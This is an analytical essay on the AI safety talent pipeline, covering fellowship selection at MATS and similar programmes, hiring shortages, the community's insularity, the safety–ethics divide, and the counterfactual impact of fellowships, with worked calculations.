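technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

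Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience is directly related to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4.

Take an invented applicant, a physics doctoral student, with 3 for research skill, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. The grader considers her research adjacent. Her technical execution is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7, and her score is

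0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.275 + 0.945 + 0.45 = 2.67.

The mean score was 2.46 among empirical applicants at the mentor stage and 1.78 among nearly all of those rejected earlier, so she would probably have advanced. If the grader had called the same research distant, she would have scored 2.30, below the mentor-stage mean.

MATS chose the weights by judgement. The analysts calculated which weights would best predict the mentors' rankings. Research skill rose to 57% of the total, mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the original ones, so the exact weights matter less than how well the grader judges each skill.

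### Errors of selection

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests whether mentors agree with the score by comparing pairs of people at the mentor stage, one ranked by a mentor and one not ranked by any. The ranked person had the higher score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is 82% across all empirical applicants, but this overstates how well the score predicts mentors' rankings, because most low scorers never reached a mentor who could have ranked them.

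The score did worse with people whom one mentor already knew. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, runs his own selection. MATS (2025) announced a five-week online trial for about 32 of his applicants, with places for about 8 of them afterwards. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees who also went through the general selection. Mentors ranked 8 of the 14 whom the score rejected (57%) and 5 of the 9 whom it passed (56%). The groups are small, and Nanda himself may have done much of the ranking, but the score gave no useful information about these 23 people. A long trial gives much better evidence but takes a lot of time, since 32 people spend five weeks each to fill about 8 places.

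The analysts recommend rejecting everyone at the mentor stage who scores below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile, arguing that this would exclude nobody with a real chance. According to their table, a cut at the 40th percentile would have removed about 33 of the 130 ranked people it covers, or one in four. Some of them had probably reached the mentors by special routes, such as an excellent coding test, and a strict minimum would close those routes.

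Mentors can only guess which applicants will do good research. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared earlier cohorts' applications with the ratings mentors gave during the programme. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. The true figures may be lower, because each cohort supplied fewer than 70 people and a model fitted to so few partly fits random variation. Coding-test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. One likely reason is that nearly everyone admitted could code well, so the test could explain little of the difference in their ratings. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to rate everything about that fellow highly.

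The most important selection mistakes at MATS are probably rejections of applicants who would have done well. MATS can find out when an admitted fellow disappoints, but it rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. It could learn more by sending mentors a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants each round, without identifying them as low scorers, and counting how many the mentors ranked.

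Some errors are administrative. SPAR first rejected the student yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, and Kairos then gave the student a place.

### Machines that grade, and machines that write

Machine grading saves a lot of reading when there are more than 2,000 applications, and it applies the same criteria to everyone. It also gives applicants a reason to write for the grader. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless the task allows it. Yet MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 people it could check, or 37%. On the answer checked for the most applicants, mentors ranked 5.1% of those whose text looked machine-written and 9.7% of those whose text looked human. Such tools make mistakes, especially with people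 who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct it, so an automatic penalty would penalize some honest applicants.

There is no clear sign that central grading changed outcomes for women. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men reached an offer or the waiting list in summer 2026, compared with 10.2% of women and 9.3% of men in the previous cohort. The numbers are too small to separate these differences from chance.

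It is harder to tell whether the grader picks better researchers. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the grader's scores for 87 applicants and their results on a take-home task designed by Anthropic. All 87 had already passed the score-based stage or come in by another route, which weakens any correlation. In a more encouraging experiment on teacher recruitment, letting GPT-4 do all the screening raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points. When human evaluators received its verdicts only as advice, they often overrode them and hired no better than before. Teaching posts are more alike than research projects, though, so the result may not apply to research.

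No grading method can settle what a fellowship should look for. Critics of MATS complain that many recent fellows can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and that the programme now mostly finds good machine-learning engineers. People who run it dispute the first claim and defend the change of emphasis, saying that most mentors want someone who can run experiments and that fellows can learn strategy on the job. Both sides may be right about different jobs. A laboratory that needs someone to run experiments next month can use a fellow who has never thought about strategy, but an organisation looking for a future research director probably can't.

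References from people already in the field may also give insiders an advantage. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. Such a referee can vouch for relevant experience, but the advantage makes it harder for capable people outside the field to get in.

### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage and about 7% of those who completed every stage.

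MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for what appears to be the summer 2025 cohort. Seven per cent of those is about 100 people. If 100 people are 4.3% of those who started an application, about 2,400 people started one. About 900 unfinished applications would therefore explain the whole difference between the 7% and 4.3% rates.

The 5.7% for summer 2026 isn't directly comparable with either figure. It counts offers, and only 108 people accepted one, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, so counting acceptances would give 4.9%. MATS had also shortened the first form and moved most of the work to later stages, so an application no longer took the same amount of effort. Of the 804 applicants who reached the mentors, nearly 16% received offers. These differences are much too small to explain the fall from 33%, but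 whether MATS became harder to enter between 2025 and 2026 can't be determined from these figures.

Comparisons of acceptance rates between programmes are even less reliable. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, and yeedrag believes that ERA made offers to about 1%. A short application form or heavy advertising can attract many applicants with little chance of getting in, which lowers the acceptance rate without making the fellows any better.

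### Mentors' time

The 1,059 people who applied to MATS streams in 2026 submitted about 8,900 applications, more than eight each. If these were spread evenly over 100 mentors, each mentor would receive 89. A mentor who spent ten minutes on each application would read for about 15 hours before interviewing anyone. Supervision would then take at least an hour a week for each fellow.

Mentors were willing to take more people than MATS had places for. The 63 people on the waiting list would have increased the intake by half. MATS has more trouble finding mentors its selection committee trusts than finding people willing to mentor. It accepted 27% of those who applied to mentor in winter 2026, down from everyone in summer 2022. The shortage of trusted mentors is part of a wider shortage of senior people.

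Research managers help a little. In an earlier cohort, the median mentor told MATS that this support had saved them four hours and helped them get 10% more done. SPAR can take more people partly because it asks everyone for less time, but its part-time, online fellows probably learn less from each other than fellows who share an office.

### What applying costs

The general form for MATS took yeedrag 4 hours, and the questions for individual streams took another 13. As an illustration, suppose everyone in the 2026 funnel had needed as long:

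2,203 × 4 + 804 × 13 = 19,264 hours,

or about 19,000 hours in total and 150 for each offer. That is nearly four weeks of full-time work per offer, without counting coding tests, work tests or interviews.

The true figure could be quite different, because this estimate rests on one careful applicant in the previous round, which used an older process. MATS (2026) reported that most people finished the shortened summer form in one to two hours. If the form took an hour and a half, the total would fall to about 14,000 hours, or 110 per offer. If 1,059 people answered stream questions instead of 804, the total would rise again to about 17,000.

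Central screening may save applicants more time than it takes. Under the older process, people seem to have answered the stream questions before anyone screened them. If all 2,203 had spent the full 17 hours, their applications would have taken about 37,000 hours in total, nearly twice as much as with central screening. Rejecting people early, even with a crude test, is therefore kinder than asking all of them for a research proposal that a mentor may barely read.

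yeedrag spent about 61 hours applying to the seven programmes and received three offers. MATS took the most time, 22 hours including the tests, and made no offer. Some of the work could be reused, because most programmes ask similar questions and the Astra fellowship at Constellation accepted the same references and coding score as MATS. To make applying less work, Pivotal has shortened its main form, which now takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor.

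### What happens to rejected applicants

Most programmes' rejection letters tell people to apply again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of those who had applied to an earlier cohort and 6.2% of newcomers. Returning applicants were a quarter of the pool but 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history is known, so many of the people mentors wanted had missed out before. The figures don't prove that reapplying helps any particular person, because although some returning applicants had probably improved, people who had come close the first time were also probably more likely to try again.

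The rejection letters differ greatly in how much else they offer. Some are a few generic sentences. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is of little use to someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, so it can suggest teaching to an overqualified applicant and a different track to someone who chose the wrong one. MATS has sent some final-stage applicants detailed feedback on their work tests, much of it written by a language model. The Horizon Accelerator, a programme for policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

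Some people in the field want programmes to go further and pass applicants on to each other. A programme could refer applicants it narrowly rejects to another with unfilled places, or enter them in a shared database, which someone is already building. Others suggest a single platform where people would keep one profile and apply to many fellowships. All of these would require applicants' consent, compliance with data-protection law, and programmes that trust each other's judgement. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list would be a good place to start, because mentors have already spent time on them and wanted to work with them.

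Sharing assessments can also spread mistakes. At present, if one programme misjudges an applicant, the next assesses them afresh. MATS rejected yeedrag, but Astra and ERA both made offers, which they might not have done if their staff had seen the MATS result before deciding. Programmes could avoid much of this risk by sharing only favourable information, such as a mentor's recommendation or a good work test.

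## Hiring and community: why posts stay open and who is kept out

AI safety organisations often get hundreds of applications for a job and still leave it open for months. One received 670 for a special-projects post. Yet many of the same organisations say that they need experienced people and that there may be little time left. In the comments on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, one reader said that when 300 to 500 people apply for each position, many capable applicants miss out, and some eventually give up and find work in other fields. The reader called this a failure of the job market.

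Some of those applications are worth very little. Recruiters interviewed in 2026 complained of CVs that matched the advertisement too perfectly, from people who couldn't discuss the listed experience on a call. One organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. Estimates of the time spent on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes, or about 6 to 56 hours for 670 applications. In 30 seconds, a recruiter will notice a familiar fellowship or a colleague's name, but probably won't work out how 15 years in a health ministry could be useful.

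### Which posts are hard to fill

The broadest review of the evidence is Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which covers the posts and documents she could find from about three years. The best-documented shortage is of senior researchers. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations want people who need almost no supervision. More than ten hiring managers similarly told BlueDot, in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, that they wanted people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently from the start.

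Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 of them wanted jobs and each supervisor could take three, the field would need about 670 supervisors, more than the 600 technical staff of all ranks that McAleese counted. Research managers could partly ease the shortage, and they don't have to be great researchers, but Zurek lists them among the hardest people to find.

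AI tools may make this worse. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, the fellowships are training many people for the kind of work that will lose value first. A reader asked whether the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had been accurate, and Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked.

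Some large organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. AI companies also tend to have their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, build safety measures into products. An outside fellowship can't easily teach that work.

Security specialists protect AI models and the companies that build them from theft and attack. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, but very few programmes train people in them. She is unsure how long the demand will last, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos may change security work.

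In policy, employers seem to want people who understand both the technology and government. Teichman heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how rules are made. Learning much of this takes practice inside an institution. Posts may also require a move to Washington or Brussels, the right citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates a year. She is least confident about this part of her review, since the most comprehensive public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023, and Teichman did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work.

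Operations staff run an organisation's hiring, money, events and contracts. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but usually want programme managers who already know it. Senior staff, such as heads of operations, are the scarcest, and an organisation may be unable to grow without them. According to Zurek, most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission. But the head of one small, established research organisation said operations hiring was no longer a major problem there, because a referral had filled the last difficult post.

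Zurek also claims that organisers in effective altruism are almost the only pool of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. Readers objected strongly. One pointed out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded over 130 years ago, has chapters in every state, and that religious, health and labour movements also employ many organisers. Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find because their job titles don't mention field-building, which sounds more like a search problem than a shortage.

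Grantmakers may be the smallest group. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million divided among 60 people would be over $3 million each. Hazell says they leave good opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Teams are growing fast (Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year), but people don't agree on whom to hire. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as a job for people who are already experts in a field, whereas Hazell took his post soon after finishing graduate school.

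There is hardly any evidence on leaders and founders beyond anecdotes about organisations that have struggled to find a director. Much of the other evidence is also weaker than it appears. Zurek had been around AI safety for four months when she published, and says that she relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, and on Coefficient Giving's staff for the section about grantmaking. Teichman's report is one of her main sources on researchers. MATS trains researchers, so it benefits when employers call fellowships an important source of staff. Several organisations agree that senior people are scarce, which is still good evidence because they are reporting their own failed searches, but it is weaker evidence of how large the shortage is.

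### Training built for researchers

Most of the field's training prepares people for research, even though many of the hardest posts to fill are outside research. A 2025 count found more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, of which only 3 were for people who didn't want to be researchers. The person who made the count had been through a selective programme for school-leavers and then spent six months applying to fellowships without success.

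Research fellowships arguably affect even people who never wanted to do research. A fellowship gives someone contacts, references and visible proof of commitment, which later help them get a job in operations or policy. Employers may therefore pass over a manager with a business degree and ten years of experience in favour of a former fellow who has never managed anyone. Zurek adds that the field gives researchers more status than the people who run its organisations, so there is little reward for taking on the risk of leading one.

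A hiring manager who read the argument would still pick the former fellow to manage a technical team, reasoning that the fellow could learn to manage people but a manager without technical understanding couldn't learn to set research priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation and seen them all drop out. This is a good argument about technical teams, but it doesn't explain why someone who runs payroll or talks to ministries should have to go through a research programme.

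New programmes are trying to fill the gap. The Astra fellowship has a field-building track, MATS has added one, and the Generator Residency is for generalists, meaning people who work in operations, management or communications. University organisers are an obvious source of recruits, but most study computer science and hope to become researchers, partly because those jobs pay better.

### What experienced applicants encounter

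The recruiters' complaints about CVs come from a 2026 study based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and with 7 people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. Thirteen of them called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

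One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This was more than the applicant would expect for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know about the earlier work.

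Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered to employers. Five people involved in hiring independently described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary. Someone who matches candidates with jobs had to screen for "taste", "judgment" and a "unique online presence", which nobody had defined. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, who commented on the study, had heard from several people in the field that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety.

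Employers who ask these questions may be confusing commitment with knowledge. Someone can care a great deal about AI risk without having read LessWrong, or learn the vocabulary in a few weeks without caring much. People may also learn the field faster than employers assume. In the team's earlier round of interviews, an organisation described a senior professional with no AI safety experience who had learned enough within weeks to be very effective in a role dealing with outside institutions. Interviewees disagreed about whether the same would work for research managers.

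The sample probably makes the field look harder to enter than it is. Most of the professionals got in touch after reading the team's first article, which was about barriers to entry and asked for people's experiences. Someone who had found a job quickly would have had little reason to reply. The team also mixed people who had found work with people who were still looking. It plans to offer its own remedy, which gives it an interest in finding a problem. The employers' accounts are more convincing because the employers were describing weaknesses in their own hiring.

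### Why employers are cautious

Employers have good reasons to choose people they know. A reference from a trusted colleague who has worked with a candidate is the strongest signal in Teichman's interviews, because it is based on months of observation. Hiring someone they know also saves time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, independent researcher Alex Altair says it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

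They also worry that staff will turn against the mission. *casebash's Shortform* discusses three people who left an organisation and then went into work that speeds up AI. casebash thinks this damaged trust and could also cost their old employer funding, since a funder might now doubt whether good work there makes the world safer overall. casebash concludes that organisations should hire more carefully. A grantmaker who had started young made a related case to Zurek for hiring young people who share the mission and letting them learn, because experienced outsiders haven't always turned out well.

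Whether caution is worth a long vacancy depends on how much time is left. Take an invented example in which the best applicant today has a 60% chance of working out, and six more months of searching would find someone with an 80% chance. A good hire does one month of useful work per month, and a bad hire costs the organisation *L* months of other people's work. If the work matters for two years,

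hire now: 0.6 × 24 − 0.4*L* = 14.4 − 0.4*L*

wait: 0.8 × 18 − 0.2*L* = 14.4 − 0.2*L*

so waiting is better if a bad hire does any damage at all. If the work matters for only one year,

hire now: 0.6 × 12 − 0.4*L* = 7.2 − 0.4*L*

wait: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2*L* = 4.8 − 0.2*L*

and hiring now is better unless a bad hire costs more than 12 months of good work. People who expect AI to transform the world very soon should therefore hire faster than other employers, not more slowly, unless they think that a bad hire would do exceptional harm. For a post with access to a company's models or a funder's money, it might.

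The example also assumes that six months of searching finds someone better. That may be optimistic, since Zurek notes that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. Informal methods make candidates harder to compare. Michelle Hutchinson (2025), in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, recommends unstructured interviews, despite the common advice to set the questions in advance. This format lets a good interviewer ask more about an unusual career, but it also lets them spend the interview talking about shared acquaintances.

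Organisations can gather evidence about candidates without relying on personal connections. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organisation observe four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship, though less research would get done. Others wanted fellowship mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering judgement, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would mostly help people who already had a fellowship place, whereas trials could help outsiders, but only if they paid enough for someone to leave a job for a month.

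### A close community

The field's history helps explain its habit of hiring acquaintances. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that academics regarded AI safety work as "very fringe" until quite recently. People who took it seriously had to find each other on forums, at retreats and through effective altruism.

Many people in AI safety now also share buildings. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) each house staff from several organisations, visiting fellows and independent researchers. Someone who works there can ask a neighbour for help with an experiment, hear about a job before anyone advertises it and earn the kind of reference employers trust most. An equally good researcher in another city has to seek help, job news and references by email.

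Some organisations recruit from one another. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Some people in the field also live together or date. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that people generally seem to handle these relationships in good faith, but that the relationships create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

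*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, is the main academic study of this community. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing and judging knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues ask how the community's social life and its research support each other. They argue that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into one community with common values and methods.

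To illustrate how people join the AI safety community, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. The student's friends, career advice and standards of evidence have all come from the same community. As people like this move into companies, universities and government, the community's ideas gain influence there. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't properly judge the community's claims about AI without understanding the moral convictions behind them.

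The study takes a critical position from the start. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", whose introduction, quoted by Tech Policy Press, argues that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say. How people came to believe that AI is dangerous doesn't settle whether it is. Parts of the study may also be out of date, if Bergal is right that a smaller share of newcomers now arrive through effective altruism.

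A close community works faster, partly because researchers can post results on LessWrong and get detailed comments without waiting months for a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. But fewer outsiders check the work. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't follow the academic literature. A group of researchers has warned that studies of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals risk repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language, when scientists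 who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did.

The harm to open disagreement is harder to measure. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which collected interviews with 17 experts, mentions insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. In the 2026 study, one applicant held back criticism of an employer's hiring process because the employer also gave references and was in close contact with other potential employers. In a field with one main funder, researchers may have similar reasons to keep quiet. Yet much of the published criticism comes from insiders. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on it. Well-known insiders can evidently challenge popular ideas, but a newcomer who needs a reference may not feel able to.

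### The divide between safety and ethics

People who study bias, surveillance and other present harms of AI usually call their field AI ethics. They seem natural recruits for AI safety, since they already examine how systems fail, but the two groups have often been hostile to each other. Critics on the ethics side argue that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to turn into changes to a model. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the mainly technical agenda of AI safety can't deal with either current or future dangers unless researchers also study the society in which people use the systems.

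In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers by whether their keywords belonged to safety, ethics or both, and looked at who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. If the two camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, about 50% would.

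The headline figure leaves out something important. For safety authors alone the share is 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. This means that for every collaboration between the camps there are 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

The numbers match exactly, so the calculation appears to allow for only two kinds of author. The divide is real between authors whose keywords come from only one field or the other, but 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers had used keywords from both. The calculation must either leave these people out or assign each of them to one field.

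Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, as in many sciences. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

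AI ethics and AI safety overlap more than the hostility between them suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that both fields study transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. Ethics papers deal more with injustice and harm that has already happened, while safety papers deal more with what future systems might do. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the conflict "apparent", though they think it still affects how people debate AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include an audit of a biased hiring tool. But they point out that the field often describes itself in ways that don't fit this definition.

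The dispute matters for recruitment because newcomers encounter it early. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* warns that they may find animosity instead of a clear disagreement, and that this can drive away people with mixed or uncertain views. Someone who has spent years auditing biased systems might be good at testing dangerous ones, but would struggle in an interview that checks for the right vocabulary.

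### Place, money and age

Introductory courses now reach people in many countries, but most jobs are in a few places. Transformer describes the field as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. Some employers require several days of in-person work tests, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't leave a job. Even people who already live in the right country may be unable to spend months in another city. In the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais asked for opportunities that don't require such a move.

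The evidence about who works in the field is weaker and consists mostly of impressions. Employers in the first round of the interview study described their colleagues as young and similar in background. One said the average age was well below that of any other sector they had worked in. MATS's selection figures showed no clear disadvantage for women, but they cover only applicants to a single programme, so they leave out people who never heard of the field or who looked at it and decided not to pursue it.

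Lack of money excludes people more directly. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field while supporting families, and others had put in hundreds of unpaid hours alongside full-time work. Three said they could afford this but knew people who couldn't. Seven no longer felt able to continue. Career transition grants exist, but one person who had changed careers described them as opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

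One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American programme that brought graduates into the civil service. Applicants from any academic field took a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem and work with others. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed could then spend two paid years finding out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a programme, but its main funder could pay for a shared assessment and some trial placements.

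## Do the programmes change careers?

Most programmes measure their success by how many former participants now work in AI safety. MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The counterfactual effect, or how much the programme changed that outcome, could be much smaller. MATS makes offers to about one applicant in 18 and favours people who have already done relevant research. Part of the high placement rate is therefore a selection effect, since some of these fellows would have found a way into the field anyway.

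### People placed and people added

Suppose a fellowship spends $30,000 on each of 100 fellows, and 80 of them go on to work in the field. If 60 would have done so anyway, the programme added 20 people to the field.

cost per person placed = $3,000,000 ÷ 80 = $37,500

cost per person added = $3,000,000 ÷ (80 − 60) = $150,000

The second cost is four times the first, and the ratio depends entirely on a number that the programme can't observe.

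| Would have entered anyway | Added | Cost per person placed | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $37,500 | $50,000 |
| 40 | 40 | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $37,500 | $150,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $37,500 | $600,000 |

The placement rate is 80% in every row. A real fellowship of this kind probably costs more than $30,000 per person. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $27,000 in stipend and computing, not counting housing, travel, meals and staff.

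Even 20 may overstate the number of people added. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a placement enlarges the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job instead. If employers could have filled half of the 20 jobs just as well, the programme added 10 people, at $300,000 each. An equally good replacement seems quite likely for junior posts with hundreds of applicants, but less likely for a post that has been open for months or for someone who starts an organisation. Employers are the best people to ask, but Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that comes close to answering the question. It reports 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

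But counting only added people leaves out the benefit of others arriving sooner. Ryan Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. If the 60 fellows in the example who would have entered anyway do so six months earlier, they add 30 years of work in total. The 20 added people contribute 200 years if human researchers can usefully work on AI safety for another ten years, but only 40 if there are two years left, in which case the head start matters almost as much. Julian Hazell, the former grantmaker, credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with making him useful much faster, though he thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless.

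### What MATS's former fellows report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work. This includes 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The survey doesn't separate jobs from internships.

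The 78% represents 56 respondents, and about 85 people didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. If they did such work at half the respondents' rate, it would be about 57%. People whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to fill in a careers survey, so the true share is likely to be below 78%.

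MATS also asked about its own influence, and 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same figure as before) said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined these two very different answers into one figure. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. About a quarter of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month.

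Thomas-Walters thinks the most important finding may be that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This is suggestive, but someone might work unpaid for two months because they couldn't get a good mentor any other way. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about the stipend than about the programme as a whole.

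Some individual accounts are more convincing because they say what would have happened without the programme. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after MATS and says it would not exist without the programme, which gave him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. A placement rate counts him the same as someone who took an internship. Other fellows were less happy, and one wrote that the experience had been slightly negative, had left them feeling that they didn't belong in the community, and had slowed their involvement.

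MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* lists what they thought had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill narrowly comes first in this table, although according to the written summary beside it, connections and résumés dominate and alumni name skill less often. That is true only if one adds résumés, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions, but the same person may have mentioned all three. In 2024, too, more alumni said that MATS had improved their skills (49%) than that it had given them credentials employers could recognise (38%).

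A programme's counterfactual effect depends on whether it mainly builds skills or improves résumés. New skills let people do more good research. A better résumé may only move a job from one applicant to another, though that still has some value if it saves an employer from sorting through 500 applications.

### People who attend several programmes

Thomas-Walters describes a dataset collected by Chris Clay as the largest on former fellows. It covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before, 72 did one afterwards, and some did both.

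Fellows from some programmes are more likely to do another fellowship afterwards. About 20% of ERA's fellows did so, compared with 7% at MATS. Under 10% of ERA's fellows had already done a fellowship elsewhere, compared with 15% at MATS. Thirteen people went directly between SPAR and MATS.

Adding up the programmes' own figures counts some people twice. Someone who did ERA, then MATS, and then joined Redwood Research is a success for both fellowships, and it is hard to say how much credit each deserves. If either fellowship alone would have been enough, removing just one would have made no difference, but removing both would have. If the person needed both, each fellowship can truthfully claim the whole career. Separate estimates of each programme's effect could therefore add up to more or less than their combined effect.

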